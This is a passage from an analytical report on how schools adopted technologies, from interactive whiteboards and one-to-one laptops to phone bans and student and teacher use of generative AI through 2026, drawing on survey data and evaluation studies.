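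Teachers used the whiteboards heavily. In 2005, 69% of primary teachers used one in at least half of their lessons. In 2007, Kitchen and colleagues found that 86% used "display technologies", a slightly broader category, that often. Among secondary teachers the share rose from 42% to 64%. American teachers had reported much less frequent computer use in 1998, but Becker's survey had asked how often students used computers, whereas a whiteboard lesson counts even if no pupil touches the board.

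Somekh and colleagues thought whiteboards spread so fast because they were immediately useful for whole-class teaching, which the government's literacy and numeracy strategies already required. This supports Cuban's explanation of which tools teachers adopt. The reasoning isn't circular, because anyone could have checked the requirement before the whiteboards arrived. One board also served thirty children and stayed on the wall, apparently switched on all day, so teachers didn't have to book a lab weeks ahead.

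Teaching changed less than the equipment did. In 2007, 80% of primary teachers used technology for whole-class activities in at least half of their lessons, but only 31% used it that often for pupils working alone. *Interactive Whiteboards for Education* (Higgins, 2010) describes an earlier government pilot that put whiteboards in more than 200 classrooms of 9- to 11-year-olds. Observers found that lessons with a whiteboard moved faster and that pupils gave longer answers. By the second year, teachers also asked more open questions, but pupils spent about seven and a half fewer minutes per lesson working in groups.

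Almost all the pilot teachers researchers interviewed thought the whiteboards motivated pupils, and 85% expected results to improve. To test this, the researchers compared national test scores in 67 pilot schools with those in 55 similar schools. After five to seven months, pupils in the pilot schools were ahead by about a tenth of a standard deviation in mathematics and science. A year later, the lead had disappeared. By then the government was already planning to expand the scheme, encouraged by the teachers' enthusiasm and the early data.

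The government also commissioned the Institute of Education to evaluate whiteboards in London secondary schools, and Schmoller (2007) reproduces the main findings. The London scheme substantially increased the number of whiteboards in core subjects, where they suited whole-class teaching, but their use varied by teacher and subject. Pupils' motivation rose only briefly, and the evaluation found no effect on test results in the first year that departments were fully equipped. The evaluators said they would have expected no effect so early, and called the transformation of secondary teaching "a long term project". TES's *Whiteboards no help* focused on harsher findings from the same evaluation, including that some pupils had become spectators.

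Somekh and colleagues found that primary pupils made more progress the longer they had been taught with a whiteboard. Among pupils with average or high earlier results, the extra progress in mathematics over two years ranged from two and a half months for average-attaining girls to five months for high-attaining boys. Low-attaining pupils gained little in mathematics, and the results for English were inconclusive. The researchers thought teachers needed about two years to change how they taught. But the whiteboards were not assigned at random, and the teachers who had used them longest may have been the keenest or the best, which could also explain the progress. The researchers also analysed several subjects and groups of pupils separately, which made it more likely that some gains would appear by chance. Higgins's comparison of similar schools is somewhat stronger evidence, though it covered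 less than two years.

### A laptop for every student in Maine

Maine gave laptops to all its seventh- and eighth-graders and their teachers from autumn 2002. The state also supplied wireless internet, technical help and training, according to the Maine Education Policy Research Institute, which the state hired to evaluate the programme. THE Journal's *Middle Schools* (2008) adds that each school had a "teacher leader" to help colleagues use the laptops in lessons, and that students could take the laptops home. These measures dealt with most of the first-order barriers that had held back computers in the 1990s.

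Laptops therefore went from scarce to universal in two grades within a single school year, as television had in American Samoa. The early reaction was enthusiastic. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Maine Laptop Program Shows Strong Results* (2003) reports a survey in which 83% of students said the laptops improved their school work and 51% of teachers said the laptops helped them develop teaching material. Six years into the programme, more than 80% of teachers said the laptops helped them vary their lessons and tailor them to individual students.

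State test scores did not rise. Silvernail (2005), in *Does Maine’s Middle School Laptop Program Improve Learning*, quotes a newspaper headline from two years into the programme: "Laptop Students Still Test The Same." In 2007 the state's evaluators said the programme was producing better writers. The Maine Policy Institute's *Maine’s Laptop Program is Improving Student Writing* objected that part of the evidence came from asking students and teachers whether they thought the laptops had helped. Morris (2017) reported in *15 Years Later, Maine’s ‘One Laptop Per Child’ Initiative Hasn’t Helped Test Scores* that scores still showed no measurable gain after fifteen years. Governor Paul LePage called the programme a "massive failure". Jacobs, an education blogger, quotes a cost of about $12 million a year, around 1% of the state's education budget.

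The laptops may have helped students even though scores stayed flat, because scores might have fallen without them. Every public school in the state got laptops at once, so there were no similar Maine schools without them for comparison. David Silvernail, who led the evaluation, told The Hechinger Report that so much else was going on in schools that it was hard to say what had made the difference. His 2011 report for the legislature found a significant effect on teaching and learning, but said that schools had carried out the programme unevenly across districts and subjects.

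The unevenness persisted into 2017, when Maine Public's *Do Laptops Help Learning* found that many students in poorer and more rural schools were still using little beyond PowerPoint and Word. Amy Johnson, one of the evaluators, told Maine Public that handing out computers did little by itself, but that scores in writing, science and mathematics had risen in classrooms with good training and school leaders who let teachers experiment. Those classrooms may have had better teachers to begin with, so her observation is weaker evidence for training than it sounds.

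### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Peru's laptop programme allowed a much fairer test. One Laptop per Child, a non-profit that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries, and Peru became its largest customer. Researchers and the government randomly chose which rural primary schools would get the laptops first, so any later difference between those schools and the others would probably be due to the programme.

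Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 schools and found that after 15 months the laptop programme had raised computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18. Students used computers far more at school and at home. They did no better in mathematics or language, and the evidence of gains in general reasoning was inconclusive.

Fifteen months may be too short for children to benefit. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed a larger group of 531 schools through ten years of official records. Schools with laptops did no better academically, and there was some evidence that their students moved up through the grades more slowly. These students became better at using computers, but they were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to go to university. Their teachers had received some training but made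 limited use of the laptops in class.

This is the strongest evidence so far that supplying devices doesn't by itself improve learning, but it comes from poor rural schools where hardly anyone had an internet connection, so it applies less to a school in Maine. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a Cato Institute research brief on the study, notes that computers have raised results elsewhere in developing countries, often through structured programmes such as after-school sessions with guided work and extra teaching time. Researchers know much less about how to build computers into ordinary lessons.

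### The iPads of Los Angeles

Los Angeles never fairly tested its plan to give every public school student an iPad. In June 2013 the school board of the district, the country's second largest, approved a first contract with Apple for about $30 million. The whole plan, including the wireless networks that schools would need, was expected to cost more than $1 billion. Each iPad came with lessons that the publisher Pearson had not finished writing.

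Within weeks of receiving the iPads that autumn, hundreds of high-school students had removed the security settings to visit blocked websites, and the district stopped letting them take the iPads home. Evaluators hired by the district visited 245 classrooms during the first year and saw Pearson's lessons being used in only one. In August 2014 the superintendent, John Deasy, suspended the contract after emails were released showing that he and his deputy had been in contact with Apple and Pearson before the bidding opened. He resigned in October. The FBI seized district records that December, and in 2015 the district demanded its money back. Apple agreed to pay $4.2 million.

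Use was already low before the scandal over the contract, because the software was unfinished, there had been little preparation and teachers had hardly influenced the purchase. The scandal would have ended the plan however good the lessons were. Maine had done better on all three of the earlier problems. In England, schools had wanted more whiteboards than the government would pay for, so they had added their own money.

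### Phones that nobody ordered

Students brought their own mobile phones to school, as they had with calculators, so schools did not have to buy them. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American teenagers with a smartphone rose from 37% in 2012 to 73% in 2014–15 and 95% in 2018. The first figure is for ownership, while the other two include anyone with access to a smartphone. A logistic curve through the first and last figures passes almost exactly through the middle one and gives a 10-to-90 time of about seven years.

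Students' phones spread no faster than American schools wired their classrooms, which took a little over six years. Families had to pay for the phones, and prices had to fall. So a technology that students bring in themselves won't necessarily spread faster than one that schools buy, but schools have no say in when it arrives.

They do have a say in what happens next. The figures below, all from NCES surveys, show the share of American public schools that banned phones. The first two rows are from the Associated Press' *'Another Learning Tool'*, the third combines figures from Ballotpedia's *State policies on cellphone use in K-12 public schools* and the National School Boards Association (NSBA), and the last is from NCES's *More than Half of Public School Leaders Say Cell Phones Hurt Academic Performance* (2025).

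| School year | All public schools | High schools | What the school banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | more than 90% | 80% | phone use |
| 2015–16 | 66% | 35% | phone use |
| 2021–22 | 76% | 43% | non-academic use in school hours |
| 2024–25 | 77% | 55% | use during any class |

The wording changed between surveys, so small differences mean little, but the fall and partial recovery in high schools are too large for wording alone to explain. Schools relaxed their bans as smartphones spread. Parents wanted to be able to reach their children, and teachers were finding ways to use phones in lessons. New York City, the largest district, lifted its ban in 2015. According to NEA Today, a teachers' union magazine, many schools had become resigned to phones, and many worried about students from poor families who had no other way to get online.

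Bans were already returning by 2020. When COVID-19 closed schools, phone rules became meaningless, according to District Administration, because many students relied on their phones for both schoolwork and entertainment. After schools reopened, state governments took over decisions they had mostly left to school boards and superintendents. Florida passed the first of the new laws in 2023. By July 2024 at least six states had restricted phones, and by the end of 2025 more than thirty had. Other countries went further and set national rules. France banned phones for pupils up to about 15 in 2018, Brazil restricted them in schools in 2025, and a South Korean law against using them in class took effect in March 2026.

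By 2026 a main dispute in the United States was how much of the school day a phone ban should cover. *Principals See Many Benefits of Cell Phone Policies But Students Remain Skeptical* (2026) reports that principals saw less inappropriate phone use and less cyberbullying under their schools' policies. Six in ten young people supported some restriction during lessons, mostly because it reduced distraction, but only one in ten supported an all-day ban. Principals may be inclined to think well of rules they enforce. The students' support for restrictions during lessons is more persuasive, since they had less reason to favour any restriction.

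Schools relaxed their restrictions on phones for a few years, when about three-quarters of teenagers had smartphones, but tightened them again when nearly all teenagers had one. The common assumption that schools eventually have to accept technology students bring in themselves was therefore wrong for phones. A ban counts as integration because it changes the school's rules, though it isn't the kind of integration that promoters of classroom technology have in mind.

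The number of schools that ban phones doesn't show how much students still use them. Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, tracked the phones of about 200 young people aged 11 to 17 for a report published in 2023. Nearly all of them used their phones during school hours, typically for about 43 minutes. Some of that use was at lunch or between classes, and the tracking predated most of the state laws, but many of these students must have attended schools that banned phones. Phones are also easier to keep out of lessons than most technologies, because a teacher can see them and a school can collect them at the door. A phone ban does not stop a student from opening a chatbot on a school laptop.

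### Spring 2020

Vander Ark reports in *Unfulfilled Promise* that by 2019 nearly every American school had broadband and there was close to one device for every student. Cheap hardware helped. Google introduced the Chromebook, an inexpensive laptop that runs mostly on web-based software, in 2011, and within four years it had 40% of the market. But not every school assigned each student a device. Some moved carts of laptops from room to room, and many did not let students take them home.

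Education Week's surveys of teachers and administrators show how quickly that changed. Before the pandemic, about two-thirds said their district had a device for every middle- and high-school student, and 42% said it had one for every elementary student. By March 2021, those shares had risen to 90% and 84%. These increases imply a 10-to-90 time of about three years in middle and high schools and a little over two in elementary schools. By comparison, Carlson's superintendents in Pittsburgh took three years to adopt modern mathematics, although they only had to decide on it. No earlier classroom device had spread as fast as these did, though the device estimates are rough and come from surveys that were not designed to be nationally representative.

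Schools had an unusually strong reason to buy devices, because students without one could not attend online lessons. They also had an unusually large amount of money. Vander Ark puts federal support for safe distance learning and connectivity at roughly $150 billion, more than sixty times the E-rate's original annual cap.

Teaching moved online within weeks of the closures in March 2020, but much of it was not live. In a federal survey of teachers and principals, 77% of public schools reported moving classes online that spring. Only 47% of public-school teachers said they gave scheduled live lessons in which students could ask questions by video or audio call. Others posted assignments or lesson recordings, or sent home paper packets. Vander Ark writes that the few school systems with well-developed digital teaching and take-home devices switched quickly and lost little learning, while most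 struggled. At least 15% of households with school-age children had no high-speed internet.

Nearly all teachers had again used the technology because they had to, and much of that use ended when the requirement did. When school buildings reopened, teachers went back to teaching in person, though some districts kept video lessons for snow days. Justin Reich, who studies educational technology at MIT, argues in MIT News' *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution* that the pandemic helped reinforce the value of learning in person. He says teachers first use a new technology to do what they were already doing, and need a good deal of time and coaching before it leads to better practices. Teachers had almost no time or coaching in spring 2020.

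Schools kept the devices and the software for handing out and collecting work. Google had launched Classroom, a free program for managing assignments, in 2014. Before the pandemic, teachers often decided whether their classes used such a program. Vander Ark argues that remote teaching pushed the remaining districts to put everyone on a common platform. A teacher who gave video lessons only during the pandemic might still set homework online in 2022.

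Buying software still didn't guarantee that anyone would use it. Vander Ark cites a pre-pandemic survey in which only 16% of the licences schools paid for were used as intended, and another study in which 67% of software products went unused. But the new laptops did weaken an old argument against phone bans, because fewer students now needed a phone to get online at school.

In the 2022–23 school year, 94% of American schools said they provided students with laptops or tablets, though some may have provided them only to students who needed them. In a Pew survey in spring 2022, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone at home and 90% to a desktop or laptop computer. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website that worked on all of these devices.

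## Students bring in AI on their own, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about 60 days. TikTok took nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years. Justin Reich and Jesse Dukes give these figures in Kappan to explain why AI took schools by surprise. The ChatGPT figure includes people of all ages using it for any purpose, so it is a poor measure of classroom use. But students and teachers began trying it almost immediately, and schools didn't have to buy anything first.

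### Three ways into a school

Reich and Dukes interviewed 35 teachers across the United States between November 2023 and May 2024, during the first full school year after ChatGPT's release. They argue that most classroom technologies go through some version of a planned process, in which a school compares products, tries one out, buys it and trains its teachers. AI skipped this process. According to the interviews, students or teachers had usually brought it in, and Reich and Dukes expected software companies to do so too.

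A social studies teacher in Oregon, called Ms. O'Neil, returned to work in autumn 2023 after two years away. She noticed that her students had all switched from Google, the default search engine on their Chromebooks, to Microsoft's Bing. Eventually she worked out that Bing gave them free access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. No colleague had warned her, and she had no training or policy to go by. In Washington, D.C., an English teacher called Mr. Hunt knew his students were secretly using ChatGPT. He told them to open it in class and have it rewrite the abstracts of academic papers for a ninth-grader, so they could tell which papers were relevant to their research. He had no guidance from his school either.

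Companies bring AI into schools by adding it to software the schools already use. In August 2026, Google opened its Gemini chatbot to students of all ages in Google Classroom, according to Education Week. Previously, only students 18 and over could use it there. The change affected only districts that had already given students some form of access to Gemini, so these districts had made some decision about AI. But Google turned the new feature on by default without asking them, and several administrators learned of it only afterwards, according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*.

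Reich and Dukes say that students also brought calculators, phones, Wikipedia and Google Translate into school on their own, to some degree. They argue that phones and laptops became cheap slowly enough for schools to buy their own equipment and write rules for students who brought theirs. Schools had no such time with ChatGPT, because nearly every secondary student already had a phone and the use of some other computer. Calculators took about six years to spread among students and smartphones about seven, which supports Reich and Dukes's argument.

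A technology that students bring in themselves is also harder to study. Researchers could measure the effects of Peru's laptops because they knew which schools had them and since when. Schools have no adoption date for ChatGPT and no agreed way of using it, and researchers can't find similar schools without it for comparison.

Some affluent schools have tried to run their usual buying process after students had already started using AI. Byram Hills, a district north of New York City, began choosing an AI platform designed for schools, but five students on a panel in 2024 all said they would use ChatGPT instead whenever they could. Five students are a very small sample, but Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) gives better evidence of the same preference. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while 14%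 used tutoring programs such as Khanmigo.

### Counting the students who use it

Interviews with 35 teachers can show that AI enters schools in several ways, but they can't show how many students use it. Several organisations have asked students directly.

The Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans aged 13 to 17 go back furthest. The share who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024 (The Star, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026). In autumn 2025, Pew asked about chatbots in general, and 54% said they had used one for schoolwork (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Some of the increase from 26% to 54% comes from the broader question.

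*More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) presents 2025 results from the American Youth Panel, which the research organisation RAND uses to survey middle-school, high-school and college students. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*, 2026). It rose from 30% to 46% among middle-schoolers and from 49% to 63% among high-schoolers (K-12 Dive).

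Common Sense Media ran two surveys in spring 2026. The one on schoolwork covered teenagers, while *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) also covered children as young as nine. Education Week reports a third survey, by Britebound, a non-profit that helps students plan for life after school. The table puts these results in order. Its figure for ages 9 to 12 combines two of Common Sense Media's percentages.

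| Date | Students | Question | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ages 13–17 | have used ChatGPT for schoolwork | 13% | The Star |
| 2024 | ages 13–17 | have used ChatGPT for schoolwork | 26% | The Star |
| May 2025 | middle school to college | use AI for homework | 48% | eSchool News |
| Sept–Oct 2025 | ages 13–17 | have ever used a chatbot for schoolwork | 54% | McClain and colleagues |
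| Oct–Nov 2025 | ages 13–18 | use AI for school | 67% | Education Week |
| Dec 2025 | middle school to college | use AI for homework | 62% | eSchool News |
| March 2026 | ages 9–12 | ever use AI of any kind for schoolwork | 60% | Common Sense Media |
| April–May 2026 | ages 13–17 | use AI tools for schoolwork | 70% | Common Sense Media |

Some estimates are much higher. Adair, Congiusta and colleagues (2025), at the College Board, estimate that 84% of high-school students use generative AI for schoolwork. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, puts the share at four in five for high-school and college students combined, according to *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026). The College Board's figure is 30 percentage points higher than Pew's, even though its data came first. Students who rarely use AI may explain part of the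 gap. Nearly 60% of high-school students told the College Board that they used it "often" or "sometimes", so about a quarter presumably use it rarely, and some of them might have answered no to a differently worded question.

When surveys disagree this much, it is best to measure the speed of adoption within a single survey that asks the same question twice. Pew's two results for ChatGPT imply a 10-to-90 time of about five years, and RAND's results for homework imply about four and a half. A logistic curve through RAND's two high-school figures reaches 72% by May 2026, close to the 70% that Common Sense Media found that spring. The match is partly luck, because the two surveys asked different questions.

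That is fast, but it has precedents, such as computers, which took a little under five years to spread through American schools in the 1980s. AI's advantage was that it had almost no slow start. Four years after the Apple II went on sale, 18% of schools had computers, whereas 13% of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork about a year after its release. The comparison understates AI's lead, because a school counted as having computers even if it owned only one, while the teenagers had used ChatGPT themselves.

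Nobody yet knows where student use of AI will level off. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (2026), a RAND report based partly on a survey of about 1,800 teenagers, found that use was still rising fast between 2025 and 2026. Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026) reported in October that four in five tweens and teens in another survey used chatbots, but that figure covers emotional support as well as schoolwork.

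Students are adopting AI despite their misgivings about it. In RAND's December 2025 survey, 67% said that using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up more than ten points in ten months, according to MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules* (2026). Most teachers, by contrast, approved of calculators years before they used them in class.

### How often, and how young

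Most of the figures above count a student who has asked a chatbot one question the same as one who uses it every night. In Pew's survey, 10% of teenagers said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% did a little. Common Sense Media asked AI users how often they used it for schoolwork. Multiplied by the share of children who use AI, its figures imply that about 55% of 16- and 17-year-olds, 45% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 32% of 9- to 12-year-olds use AI for schoolwork every week. More than half of the oldest students therefore use AI more often than the 20 times a school year that counted as frequent computer use in Becker's 1998 survey, although not necessarily in class.

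The figures for younger children depend heavily on what counts as AI. Common Sense Media found that 81% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used AI, counting the summaries that search engines place above their results, but only 58% had used a chatbot. A ten-year-old can meet the broader definition without choosing to use AI, by looking up volcanoes on Google and reading the summary at the top.

The evidence from Britain is thinner. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* found that about three-quarters of its participants had used generative AI at least once, mostly for schoolwork, though they generally thought it was of little use for their school subjects. The AI Index puts use among British university students at 67% in 2025.

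### Whose device students use

Ms. O'Neil's students seem to have found GPT-4 on the school's laptops, not on their phones. This matters for predictions because people usually expect AI to spread faster on the grounds that students have their own devices.

Early bans are uncertain evidence for the argument. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. The block didn't cover students' phones or home computers. But the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, justified the reversal by pointing to AI's potential in education, so students' access on their own devices may not have been the reason for it.

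Newer evidence on blocking is more direct. Common Sense Media reports that 44% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork in spring 2026 had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and that 59% of those had switched to a personal device. About a quarter of teenage users had therefore used a personal device to get around a block.

Many children also use AI on school devices. In Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 78% of AI users said they used it on their own phone, computer or tablet, 44% on a school device and 26% on a shared family device. Some used more than one of these, but at least 30% used neither a school device nor a family one, so they must have relied almost entirely on their own. 22% did not use their own device at all. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 36% did not use their own, and nearly half used a school device. The questions covered every use of AI, so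 the share using school devices may be higher for schoolwork.

AI can appear on school laptops without schools having asked for it. In California, most districts had given students Chromebooks during the pandemic. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting As* (2025) reports that some teachers said Google Lens, which identifies what is on the screen, had made academic honesty impossible to enforce. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, raised the same problem. PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds* reports that AI Mode completed all 180 mathematics problem sets and humanities essays that Common Sense Media's testers gave it. Schools could not turn AI Mode off on their own Chromebooks. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, reports that by November 2026 Google was planning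 an "on/off" switch for AI in schools.

A lack of devices does not explain why university students in the United States and Britain use AI less than students in some poorer countries. The AI Index reports that 95% of university students in Indonesia used AI in 2025, along with 83% in Kenya and 79% in Brazil, compared with 67% in both the United States and Britain. The true gaps could be smaller, because surveys in poorer countries may reach mainly students who are already online.

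Differences in AI use between American families also seem to depend more on encouragement than on equipment. RAND's report on parents found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to use it more, and that this contributes to an income gap in AI use for schoolwork.

Students' phones were therefore only part of AI's advantage over the film projector. AI was also free, needed no installation, and ran on existing equipment, including the laptops and classroom wiring that schools had spent three decades buying through the usual process. Without phones, many students would still have found ChatGPT on a Chromebook, though a district could have blocked it more effectively.

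### Traffic, school networks and phone bans

Three kinds of evidence could in principle show how much of AI's spread depends on students, and which devices they use: traffic over the school year, records from school networks, and data from schools that lock phones away.

If students account for much of ChatGPT's traffic, it should fall in the summer, as it did in 2023. Similarweb (2024), a company that estimates website visits, put the peak at 1.8 billion visits in May, followed by a decline that lasted all summer. It estimated that the share of users aged 18 to 24 also fell, especially in the United States. But traffic didn't recover when students went back in the autumn, and in June 2024 Similarweb projected a record 2.9 billion visits. Either students were never the main cause of the 2023 slump, or by 2024 so many other people were using ChatGPT that the students' summer absence no longer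 showed in the total.

A steeper summer fall in 2025 got more attention. It appeared in data from OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many AI models. ChatGPT use there peaked at 97.4 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, on 27 May, then averaged 36.7 billion a day in June, less than half May's average, according to Sherwood News' *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (2025). TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools and classes resume* (2025) reports that use was back up to 78.3 billion tokens on 18 September. Futurism notes that OpenRouter's 2.5 million users are only some of the people who use ChatGPT. Teenagers doing homework are more likely to use ChatGPT's own website.

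*From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) tracked American searches for ChatGPT within Google's Science category during the 2024–25 academic year. The searches rose and fell with terms, examinations and holidays, much as searches for "kinetic energy" did. This is good evidence that students use ChatGPT for schoolwork. The pattern doesn't show whether they use it on phones or laptops, because schoolwork on both would fall during holidays.

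Records from school devices come mostly from companies that sell monitoring software. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers 1,312 American districts from December 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 students held those conversations, an average of ten each. That is only about 90 students per district, far fewer than the surveys would suggest. The software may have covered only some students in each district, and it monitored chatbots, so it would have missed AI in search results. It is also possible that most students who say they use AI on school devices do so only now and then.

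ChatGPT accounted for 42% of those conversations and Gemini for 21%, but by mid-April Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT, according to Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026). On school devices, at least, a chatbot from a company that already supplied schools was displacing the one students had found for themselves. AI that first arrived through students may spread as part of the software that schools buy.

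Phone bans should provide the cleanest test, since they remove one kind of device and leave the other. Researchers at Stanford and other universities studied about 4,600 schools that used Yondr's lockable phone pouches. In schools that kept phones locked up all day, the share of students using them in class for non-academic purposes fell from 61% to 13%, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *What did the largest study on school cellphone bans find*. These figures measure phone use, not AI use, but they show that a strict ban can prevent most phone use during lessons. Weaker bans do much less. *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* (Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff, 2026) found that teenagers' phone use at school increased during the 2025–26 school year, although nearly all schools had some kind of ban. The increase was smallest where the rules were strictest.

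AI use kept growing while school phone bans spread. The share of students using AI for homework rose by 14 percentage points between May and December 2025. This rules out that students needed a phone in class to use AI, but they may still have needed one at home, where they do most of their homework and school bans don't apply.

In November 2026 the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, reported that many students still used technology to cheat, and suggested stricter bans on phones and other personal devices (Modan, 2026, *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours*). These bans would not affect school laptops.

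### Homework changes before lessons do

Students who brought in AI on their own didn't have to wait for schools to provide it, and the first were using it within months. This affected homework most, because students can change how they do homework without anyone's agreement. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork in spring 2026, 25% said they sometimes used an answer unchanged, which is about one in six of all teenagers. In the same group, 45% used AI to come up with ideas, and 43% used it to check answers they had already worked out.

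Teachers, however, decide what happens in lessons. A teacher in southern California told Reich and Dukes that AI "hasn't forced me to change much" and was one more thing to deal with. In December 2025, 63% of high-school students were using AI for homework, but only about one in three middle- and high-school students said their school had a schoolwide rule about it, according to K-12 Dive.

Widespread use at home pressures schools to respond. *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School* (Boryga, 2025) quotes Reich as saying that cheating is the main reason most school leaders start dealing with AI. A school can respond by keeping AI out. Reich described teachers returning to composition notebooks and universities returning to paper exam booklets. *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Frederick County's school board voted 6–1 in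 October 2026 to restrict AI from pre-kindergarten to twelfth grade, weeks after Gemini arrived in Google Classroom. These changes count as integration, just as phone bans do. Reich and Dukes themselves warn against treating arrival as inevitable, and say that educators should push AI back out if it harms learning more than it helps.

Supervised writing keeps students from using AI on essays they write in class, but they can use it on homework as easily as before. To set homework that is still worth doing, teachers need to know which uses of AI help students learn, and they can't find that out just from how quickly students adopt it. By September 2025 Reich had interviewed nearly 100 teachers, and all of them said they needed a policy and training. He told Boryga that nobody could yet say what the right policy or training would be.

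## Teachers take up AI, 2022 to 2026

American teachers took up AI about as quickly as their students did. By 2025, 54% of students and 53% of teachers of core subjects were using it, according to RAND figures in eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). Teachers had lagged well behind students in adopting calculators. But much of the growth in teachers' use of AI has been in tasks where students don't see them using it, such as writing a quiz or an email to parents. By autumn 2026, two American surveys suggested that the growth had stopped, with about four in ten teachers still not using AI.

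### What principals remember

Principals report the steepest rise in AI use. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 American principals between December 2025 and February 2026. They asked whether teachers at each school had been using generative AI for teaching-related tasks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The share who said yes was 6% for 2022, about 20% for 2023 and 90% for 2025. These figures imply that adoption took about two and a half years to go from 10% to 90% of schools, roughly half the time it took for schools to get their first computer. The comparison is fair because both measures count a school as an adopter even if it has adopted very little.

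One teacher using AI could be enough for a principal to answer yes. If one in thirteen teachers used AI, and they were spread randomly across schools, about nine in ten schools with thirty teachers would have at least one user. The principals didn't think that most of their teachers used AI for any particular task. On average, they guessed that 40% used it for administrative work and 37% for planning lessons.

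Like Carlson's superintendents, the principals answered from memory. Some said their teachers had started using AI before June 2022, at least five months before ChatGPT came out. A few teachers may have tried earlier tools, but more likely some principals got the year wrong.

The principals' figure for 2023 looks too low. Only a fifth of them said their teachers had started using AI by June. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18% of teachers told RAND that autumn that they used AI for teaching. At that rate, almost every school with thirty teachers would have had at least one user. Some teachers may have started over the summer, and RAND defined AI broadly, but many principals probably hadn't noticed what their teachers were doing. If so, the principals' answers make adoption look faster than it was, because part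 of the increase came from principals finding out about use that had already begun.

Fewer than 2% of the principals whom Campos and Singleton contacted took part. The researchers weighted the answers to match the country's schools on poverty, income and race. But principals who like AI may have been more willing to take a 15-minute survey about it, and weighting can't correct for that.

### Counting individual teachers

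Surveys of teachers show a slower rise from a similar starting point. The figure for autumn 2023 was 18%. In spring 2024, RAND found that 25% of English, mathematics and science teachers had used AI for planning or teaching that school year. In *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, Kaufman, Woo and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the first survey covered teachers of every subject.

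Gallup found that six in ten public-school teachers used an AI tool for their work during the 2024–25 school year (Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*). For 2025–26, the figure was 59% of educators (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*).

The EdWeek Research Center, Education Week's polling arm, measures the share of teachers who say they use AI "a little", "some" or "a lot". *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026) gives the results up to 2025, when the share nearly doubled in a year. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, November 2026) reports that use had held steady over the past year. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 teachers for the broadcaster NPR, found about the same share.

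| Date | Teachers | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | all | use AI at least "a little" | 34% | Langreo |
| Autumn 2023 | all subjects, public schools | use AI for teaching | 18% | Diliberti and colleagues |
| 2024 | all | use AI at least "a little" | 32% | Langreo |
| Spring 2024 | English, mathematics and science | have used AI for planning or teaching this school year | 25% | Kaufman and colleagues |
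| 2024–25 | public schools | have used an AI tool for work this school year | 60% | Ash |
| 2025 | core subjects | use AI | 53% | eSchool News |
| 2025 | all | use AI at least "a little" | 61% | Langreo |
| 2025–26 | all educators | used AI tools last school year | 59% | Brenan |
| April–May 2026 | all | have ever used AI to help with work | 62% | Ipsos |

The RAND and EdWeek Research Center results for 2023 differ mainly because EdWeek's figure includes teachers who had experimented with AI and gone no further. In RAND's survey, 18% of teachers said they used AI for teaching, and another 15% said they had tried it at least once. Together they make 33%, almost the same as EdWeek's 34%.

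The surveys also used different definitions of AI. According to Education Week (2024), the tools that teachers named most often in RAND's 2023 survey included Google Classroom and Khan Academy. The 2024 survey listed ChatGPT, Khan Academy and Amazon's Alexa as examples of AI. Some of the teachers RAND counted as early AI users may therefore never have used a chatbot, so the share using generative AI in 2023 was probably below 18%.

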